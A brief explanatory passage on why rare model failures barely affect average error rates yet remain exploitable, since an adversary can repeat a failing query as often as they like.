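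Rare failures hardly affect the average error rate. A kind of query that occurs once in a million will come up about 1,000 times in a billion. If the model always gets it wrong, that adds 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate. A random test set of 100,000 queries has about a 10% chance of containing an example, but someone trying to make the system fail can send the same query as often as they like.
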